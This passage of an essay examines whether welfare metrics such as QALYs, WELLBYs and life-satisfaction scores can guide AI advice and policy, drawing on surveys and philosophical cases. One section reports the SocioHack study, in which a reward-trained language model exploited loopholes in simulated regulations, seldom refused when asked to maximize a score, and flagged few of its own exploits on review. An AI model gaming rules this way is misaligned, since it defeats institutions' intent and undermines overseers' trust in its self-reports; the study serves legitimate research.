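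Public consultation is one alternative. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 people, chosen to be demographically representative, to draft principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. The model showed less social bias than before and performed equally well on other tests. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed some of its rules for model behavior where they differed from public opinion, but it kept the final say and turned down some requests.

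Decentralization is also difficult because a community that adapts a model to its values may include members who don't share them, such as a teenager in a strict religious town who asks about leaving. Letting each user choose the model's values would help the teenager, but it would also let people choose flattery. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that when values truly conflict, designing AI involves moral choices that better measurement won't remove.

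### Models that learn to exploit institutional rules

AI systems also advise on policy, where an institution's rules may supply the score for their advice. A rule for funding treatments below a set price per QALY has a measurable outcome, a cut-off and some exceptions. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, argue that such rules resemble the rewards used in AI training, and that a model may learn to exploit them the way models exploit those rewards.

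To test this, the researchers built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of these, they took real regulations in which people had once found loopholes and removed the amendments that later closed them. A language model read the rules and the scoring system and wrote a plan to get a high score. Another model simulated the outcome, and plans with better scores earned more reward. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, the researchers added a rule against it and continued training.

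On average, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that regulators had closed. About 91% of the strategies it found matched a known loophole. In a simulation of American drug-patent rules, its early discoveries matched reforms from 2003 and 2013, in that order. Later ones matched reforms that Congress has debated but not passed.

Training accounts for only part of the result. When Liu and colleagues took the same number of plans from the untrained model, those plans covered 54% of the historical loopholes. The cases were public, so the model may have read about some of them before the experiment. In 20 invented worlds, the untrained model covered 61% of the planted loopholes and the trained model covered 52%. Training did help the model keep finding new strategies in realistic rule systems as the researchers closed off the old ones.

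The usual safeguards did little. Models often refused direct requests for weaknesses in a rule, but they almost never refused when the task was to maximize a score. When the trained model reviewed its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found. Penalties up to 20 times the original size delayed the discovery of the first loophole but barely reduced the total number found.

AI models played the institution and judged the matches, all in simulation. Two people labeled a sample of 100 matches, a third settled their disagreements, and the AI judge agreed with the final labels in 93 cases. A real regulator has lawyers, deadlines and the power to investigate, so the 61% doesn't predict how often a model would succeed outside the simulation.

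SocioHack tested institutional rules rather than welfare metrics. Neither it nor the experiments at Meta and OpenAI used QALYs or WELLBYs as the reward, so they don't directly measure how a model would exploit a health weight or a life satisfaction score. A health agency could run a test like SocioHack on its own rules before adopting them. Liu and colleagues recommend this kind of stress test, with human experts checking whatever the model finds.

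## What the metrics would miss even if measured perfectly

Suppose nobody could exploit a score, a given survey answer meant the same thing for every respondent, and every forecast came true. Advice that maximized the score could still be wrong, because the score might leave out something that matters or give it too little weight.

Suppose a person is choosing between two jobs. One pays $80,000 a year and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep a night. The other pays $140,000, but its unusual hours allow only about 6. An adviser trying to maximize GDP would usually recommend the job with the higher salary, and one trying to maximize QALYs would probably recommend the job that allows more sleep. An adviser trying to maximize life satisfaction would recommend whichever job would leave the person more satisfied with their life. This last recommendation seems closest to what a good friend would say,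 but people don't always choose the option that would satisfy them most.

### Choosing against one's own happiness

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, put this choice and 12 others to 2,699 people. They were patients in a Denver waiting room, a national sample of Americans, and students at Cornell University. Most of them said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. The two answers matched 83% of the time on average, but the mismatches mostly ran in one direction:

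| Choice | Same answer to both questions | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income (Denver) | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Sleep or income (national sample) | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Sleep or income (Cornell) | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Sociable college or selective college (Cornell) | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Career they love or practical career (Cornell) | 62% | 35% | 3% |
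| Apple or orange (Cornell) | 95% | 3% | 2% |

The Cornell figures leave out students who expected to be equally happy with either option. The fruit question tested the method, since little besides enjoyment should matter when choosing fruit, and there students' choices almost always matched their predictions of what would make them happier. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favored money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

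Predicted happiness was still by far the best single guide to what people chose. Their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status also helped explain their choices. A student who picks the practical career may want to support her parents, and advice based only on her own satisfaction would miss that.

She may also be making a mistake. Some psychologists think people give too much weight to things that are easy to count, such as salary, and too little to how they will feel. If so, the satisfaction score would be a better guide for her than her own choice. The surveys can't show which explanation is right, and the choices in them were imaginary. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* describes a follow-up with students from 23 medical schools who had just ranked the hospitals where they hoped to train. Even in this real and important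 decision, their trade-offs differed substantially from those that would have maximized their expected well-being.

### What people want most

A larger survey asked what else people want. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, collected over a million choices about 126 aspects of life from 3,358 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Respondents first rated how much of each aspect they had, from 0 to 100. They then chose between small changes, such as 4 more points of financial security or 5 more points of sleep. In the model, apart from random error, a person chooses aspect A over aspect B when:

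value of a point of A × points of A gained > value of a point of B × points of B gained

Varying the sizes of the changes shows how much people value a point of each aspect. The main estimates use 574,282 choices by the 896 people who rated all 126 aspects. Parents valued a point of their children's health at 67 times a point of the average aspect. Next came the health of a spouse or partner, then that of parents and siblings. Everything in the top ten concerned family or loved ones. A point of life satisfaction was worth only about twice the average.

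Life satisfaction's exact rank among aspects of well-being may not mean much. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked more than 4,600 Americans about 136 such aspects. Life satisfaction ranked 13th and the ladder question that Gallup also uses ranked 103rd, although researchers usually treat the two as near equivalents.

The low value respondents placed on life satisfaction is also weaker evidence against the WELLBY than it seems. They had to imagine each aspect changing while all the others stayed the same, so they were valuing a point of satisfaction without the things that usually make people satisfied, including healthy children. A mother who would give up her own satisfaction for her son's health isn't rejecting a policy score that adds up everyone's satisfaction, because her son's counts too. The finding is a stronger objection to advice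 that considers only the satisfaction of the person asking.

The sample had a larger share of college graduates than the American population and smaller shares of Black, Hispanic and high-income people. Parents may also feel that they have to put their children first when a researcher asks. Differences in how embarrassing it would be to admit wanting each thing explained about 15% of the variation in the estimates, but removing that influence barely changed the ranking. The conclusions have also softened. *Essays on the Development and Measurement of Human Capital*, a July 2026 thesis by Kundu, one of the researchers, summarizes the top priorities as family, money and health, in no definite order, and describes happiness and life satisfaction as important too.

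Moral goals did poorly in the online survey, where "You doing your duty" ranked 103rd and "You feeling generous" 107th. But in *People almost universally value having good character, happiness, health, meaning, and relationships* (Lomas, Felton and colleagues, 2026), 131,487 people in 22 countries gave "being a good person" the highest average importance, 8.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for being happy. Both results can be right, because people may care greatly about being good but think they already are, and so wouldn't give up much to be slightly better.

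These surveys show that people want more than the three metrics measure, but not that they are right to want it. Philosophers have tried to show that a metric is wrong by describing cases in which following it seems clearly bad.

### Contentment with very little

People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to expect little and be content with it. The economist Amartya Sen argues in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) that measures of happiness therefore understate how badly off they are. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, but only 2.5% of them said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of widowers.

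A better questionnaire might reveal the widows' true health, but it wouldn't help if their contentment was real. Suppose girls in one region can't go to school, and as women they rate their lives at 7. Opening the schools would raise this only to 7.1, because education would also bring ambitions they couldn't fulfill. A course in accepting one's lot costs the same and would raise it to 7.4, so a ministry that maximized life satisfaction would fund the course instead of the schools.

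Defenders of the metric reply that adaptation is rarely so complete. *Ecological Engineering*, an article on how surroundings shape people's choices, reports that failing to meet basic needs significantly affects well-being, even though people adapt to much else. *What Do People Want?* also found that people with less of something usually valued an extra point of it more, which wouldn't happen if deprivation reliably stopped people wanting more. And an outsider who dismisses a woman's contentment as false may be failing to respect how she sees her own life, a concern also raised in the dispute over disability and the QALY.

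These replies make the ministry's mistake less common, but they don't remove it for a woman who has adapted fully, and she may be among the worst off. *What we talk about when we talk about life satisfaction*, a forum post, suggests that people treat a 10 as the most satisfying their life could be, judged by the life they have had so far and others close to it. If so, someone could sincerely answer 9 without considering the lives the school would make possible.

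### Pleasant lives built on falsehoods

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. A person floating in a tank would feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and wouldn't know that none of it was real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they are. If he was right, a perfect score for happiness could still be a poor guide to how well someone's life is going.

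No ministry has such a machine, but ordinary deception raises the same problem. Suppose a man wrongly believes that his wife loves him and his colleagues admire him, and he will never find out otherwise. An adviser trying to maximize his life satisfaction would help hide the truth from him.

One reply is that people refuse the machine mainly because they prefer what they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by asking students to imagine they were already on a machine and could leave. About half said they would stay. If everyone cared decisively about reality, nearly all should have chosen to leave. But those who wanted to leave seem to care about something besides experience, so the result weakens Nozick's argument without defeating it.

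Another reply is to count only satisfaction that would survive learning the truth. The philosopher L. W. Sumner defends a view of this kind in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). This view handles the deceived husband well, but it makes the score much harder to obtain. A survey answer is no longer enough, because somebody has to find out which beliefs each person's satisfaction rests on and whether they are true.

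### One person's agony and a million small pleasures

Adding up well-being also ignores who gets it. Giving priority to the worst off, which respondents in Layard and Oparina's survey supported, can partly fix this. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference in another British sample, regardless of people's politics.

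But extra weight for the worst off may not be enough when many people gain a little. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. He is getting painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match that has an hour left. Suppose the shocks lower his well-being from 8 to 0 for that hour, and an interruption would lower each of a million viewers' well-being from 8 to 7.99.

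| | Jones's loss if he waits | Viewers' total loss if the match stops | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up points | 8 | 10,000 | 1,250 |
| Adding up square roots of points | 2.8 | 1,768 | 625 |

Even with square roots, the total is higher if Jones is left where he is. The ministry could avoid this result by giving absolute priority to whoever is worst off, but it might then have to spend its whole budget on barely helping one very sick patient.

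Some welfarists accept the verdict about Jones. Governments already let small benefits to many people outweigh severe harm to a few, for example by setting speed limits they know will lead to some deaths. But no driver is certain to be the one who dies, and drivers also benefit, whereas Jones is already in pain.

### Promises, rights and the freedom to choose

Suppose a man dying on a desert island asks his only companion to give his savings to a racing club. She promises, and nobody else ever learns of it. When she gets home, a hospital could do far more good with the money. Giving it to the hospital would probably score higher on all three metrics, yet many people think her promise gives her a reason to pay the club.

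Welfarism, the view that only people's well-being matters in itself when we compare outcomes, excludes such a reason. In *Preferences for Rights*, Caspi, Gilman and Rafkin (2023) tested how many people are welfarists by giving 1,800 online participants choices about low-income people in Memphis, Tennessee. In one experiment, a lottery had awarded something to one of two people in the same position, and neither knew the result. Participants could pay to stop the researchers from running the lottery again. A welfarist has no reason to pay, because the two people would benefit equally from winning.

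Another experiment tested whether participants valued other people's freedom to choose. Participants could pay to let a recipient choose between cash and a good or service, instead of just sending the cash.

| | Legal or health care | Bus tickets or gym membership |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to keep the lottery's result | 53% | 46% |
| Would pay to offer the choice, though at least 90% sure the recipient would take the cash | 55% | 39% |

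When legal or health care was at stake, 73% of participants gave a non-welfarist answer in at least one of the two experiments. Some of them may have misunderstood the task, but confusion should affect choices about bus tickets as much as choices about lawyers, so the gaps of 8 and 16 percentage points between the columns are better evidence than the 73% figure. Some of the choices about lawyers were real, while those about health care were hypothetical.

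Respect for rights can also mean less help for the people who need it most. Participants dividing resources among ten people with different incomes were 64% more likely to give a share to everyone, leaving less for the poorest, when the resource was legal or health care than when it was cash or one of the neutral goods.

The metrics can also miss the value of autonomy. An adult might refuse a blood transfusion for religious reasons and then lose consciousness. A doctor could secretly give her the blood, and she would live another 40 years without finding out. This would increase total QALYs. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives a welfarist reason to respect her refusal, since people usually know their own interests best and develop by making their own choices. That is a good reason for a general rule, but it is weak here because the doctor may be certain that the transfusion would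 give her a longer and happier life.

### Animals and future people

A chicken subsidy could raise GDP and shoppers' life satisfaction while millions more birds spend their lives in crowded sheds. None of the three metrics would count the birds' suffering. The fault is in the metrics, not in the idea of adding up well-being. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, argued in 1789 that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer. A ministry that wanted to include the birds would have to judge how a bad day for a chicken compares with a bad day for a person, and whether a chicken's life is worth living at all.

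Future people can't answer surveys either, though analysts can forecast their health and satisfaction. The harder problem is that policies affect who will exist. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that using up natural resources would change whom people meet and when they have children. After a century or two, everyone alive might be someone who wouldn't otherwise have been born. If their lives are worth living, the policy hasn't made them worse off, but most people still think it was wrong.

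Adding up WELLBYs condemns the policy if it leaves the same number of people less satisfied. When the numbers differ, the result depends on how the analyst combines them. Suppose the neutral point is 2:

| | Population | Average satisfaction | WELLBYs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 10 million | 8 | 60 million |
| Future B | 100 million | 2.7 | 70 million |

Future B has the higher total, so ranking by total favours it, although everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Parfit called this kind of conclusion repugnant. Ranking by average avoids it, but counts a happy child's birth as a loss if the child is slightly less happy than everyone else. Perfect forecasts wouldn't help the ministry choose between the total and the average.

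### How welfarists answer

Welfarists have a better reply to most of these cases than accepting the result. People live better where people keep promises and rights are secure. If a ministry broke a promise whenever doing so would gain a few WELLBYs, people would soon stop relying on its word. Welfarists can therefore choose the rules with the best effects and follow them even when breaking one would do slightly more good.

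Fairness can also be part of well-being. If people care whether others have lawyers, providing lawyers satisfies both them and the clients. Caspi and colleagues prove that when enough people care about rights in sufficiently distinct ways, a score based only on well-being can give the same results as one that values rights directly.

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 2001 that any departure from welfarism can make everyone worse off. Suppose two policies leave each person equally well off, but one breaks a promise. A non-welfarist prefers the policy that keeps it. Now suppose the promise-breaking policy also gives everyone a small extra benefit. If the benefit is small enough, the non-welfarist still prefers to keep the promise, although everyone would be better off if the government broke it.

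This shows that non-welfarism can require choosing what is worse for everybody, and some non-welfarists would accept that. The woman from the desert island already knows that the living would be better off if she gave the money to the hospital. The argument will persuade people who find it absurd to make everybody worse off, and it assumes that nothing but well-being could justify doing so.

Counting the effects of a broken promise is a weaker defense of these metrics when the promise was secret, because people can't lose trust over a promise they never hear about. A welfarist score also counts people's concern for rights only as strongly as they feel it. If most voters stopped caring whether an unpopular minority had lawyers, providing those lawyers would add less to the score.

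### When added weights only restate a judgment

A ministry could instead put rights directly into the score, using the method in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*. When Benjamin and colleagues asked people to vote between policies for the whole country, political rights and compassion toward the poor got high weights alongside health and family. An index could combine aspects of well-being using those weights. This would be an attempt to answer Sen's objection that well-being alone doesn't give enough information for moral judgments, because the index would count some of the missing information as aspects of well-being.

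The weights are reliable only for small changes. The index also helps only if weights drawn from some cases still hold in others. Suppose the ministry subtracts a penalty, P, from the WELLBY total each time it breaks a promise. Officials have already judged two cases, and now face three more:

| WELLBYs gained by breaking the promise | Officials' own judgment | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Keep it | P is more than 100 |
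| 500 | Break it | P is less than 500 |
| 50 | None yet | The score favors keeping it |
| 300 | None yet | The score could go either way |
| 600, but families moved to the town because of the promise | Keep it | No single value of P fits |

The score is of some use in the third case because it extends the officials' earlier judgments to a decision they hadn't made. In the last case, officials have to either add a second penalty, for promises that people have relied on, or change their minds. They might then want to distinguish promises made under pressure, promises to children, and promises by a previous government.

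With enough penalties, the score can match any list of judgments. Anyone can turn a ranking of options into a score by giving the worst option a 1, the next a 2, and so on. Such a score always matches the judgments because it only restates them, so it can't be used to check them. A useful score must be able to conflict with the officials' judgment in the last case and give them a reason to reconsider.

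A penalty may also misrepresent what a promise is. If each broken promise lowers the score by P, the ministry should break one of its own to stop two other ministries from breaking theirs. Nozick argued that rights limit what a person may do and are not something to maximize. The ministry could copy this limit by counting its own broken promises more heavily than anyone else's. But each ministry would then need a different score, and the scores would no longer rank outcomes from a common point of view.

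### What a score leaves out of advice

Even if the better option always scored higher, the score alone would be incomplete as advice. Someone choosing between two jobs who learns only that one scores 0.3 points higher can't tell whether the difference comes from extra sleep, better colleagues or a shorter commute. If it comes from the commute and she is about to move house, the advice may no longer apply. If she also had the reasons, she could notice this, argue with them, and remember them for her next decision.

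A person may not know what she wants. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* describes the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that people deciding whether to have a child should choose not to if they rely solely on the available data to maximize their expected satisfaction. Few people would accept that this settles the question. Becoming a parent can change what a person cares about, so she has to decide whether to go by her present values or the ones she would acquire.

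A woman deciding whether to have a child could get a perfect forecast that puts her life satisfaction at 7 out of 10 either way. It wouldn't show her that the two scores describe different lives, each judged by what she would care about in that life. A good adviser might ask what she admires in the parents she knows, or what she would regret giving up. Answering these questions could change what she wants, which a score can't do if it takes her wants as given.

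### When people adopt the metric as their own value

Scores can also change what people want, and not always for the better. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this process value capture, in a 2024 paper of the same name. A person begins with values that are rich and subtle, or still developing. An institution offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version takes over in the person's own thinking. For example, someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring about the step count instead.

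One of Nguyen's examples is the American ranking of law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder had studied. Before the ranking, applicants had to work out what they wanted from a legal education, since schools differed in their aims. Afterwards, many tried to get into the highest-ranked school that would take them, when they might otherwise have thought about what they wanted.

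Goodhart's law describes a measure drifting away from a goal, whereas in value capture a person adopts the measure as the goal. The gap between the two then seems to close, and the person can no longer see that anything is missing. Oregon's commissioners could reject their computer's first list because they still had their own views about which treatments mattered. If they had come to define good medicine as a low cost per QALY, they would have had no grounds for complaint.

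Adopting a metric isn't always harmful. A runner who cares only about her time for six months may enjoy the simplicity and drop the goal after the race. A metric can also be better than the values it replaces. A doctor who favored patients he liked would do better to care about QALYs. Nguyen mainly worries about values that people adopt ready-made from an institution. Institutions have to use measures that work for everyone, so those measures can't closely fit any one person's life.

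### The standard behind the word "wrong"

All these objections assume that a metric can give the wrong answer. Leaving Jones to suffer scores higher, and people conclude that something is wrong with the score. This suggests an argument:

1. A metric can be wrong about which option is better.
2. It can be wrong only by failing to match some other standard.
3. So "better" doesn't just mean "scores higher on the metric".

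The philosopher G. E. Moore made a similar point in *Principia Ethica* (1903). People can sensibly ask whether something pleasant is good, and the question would be pointless if "good" meant "pleasant". They can also sensibly ask whether something that raises QALYs, life satisfaction or GDP is good.

Moral realists believe that some answers to moral questions are true whatever anyone thinks, and that these truths are the further standard. In their view, the case of Jones reveals an error in the metric, much as an experiment can reveal a fault in an instrument. Early thermometers gave different readings, and nobody could look up the real temperature to see which was right. Scientists still improved them by comparing instruments and working out why they differed. Realists can hope to improve measures of well-being in a similar way.

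Skeptics about moral truth can accept the whole argument but deny that it leads to realism. The further standard could be what people care about, or what they would care about after careful thought. Similarly, a map of Middle-earth can be wrong because it doesn't match Tolkien's books, even though Middle-earth doesn't exist. J. L. Mackie went further in *Ethics* (1977), agreeing that moral claims presuppose objective values but concluding that the claims are false because no such values exist. If he was right, people who call a metric wrong do assume an objective standard, but their assumption is no evidence that one exists.

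The two sides disagree most clearly about whether everyone could be mistaken. Suppose everyone knew all the facts, reflected for a long time, and agreed that the suffering of chickens doesn't matter. A realist can say that they would all be wrong. A skeptic who bases the standard on people's considered concerns has to say either that they would be right, or that they would be wrong by the standards of people today.

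Lomas and colleagues found broadly similar priorities in 22 countries, but this doesn't settle whether there is a truth about value for people to detect. Humans everywhere get ill, raise children and depend on one another, so they would probably value health, family and good character even if there were no such truth.
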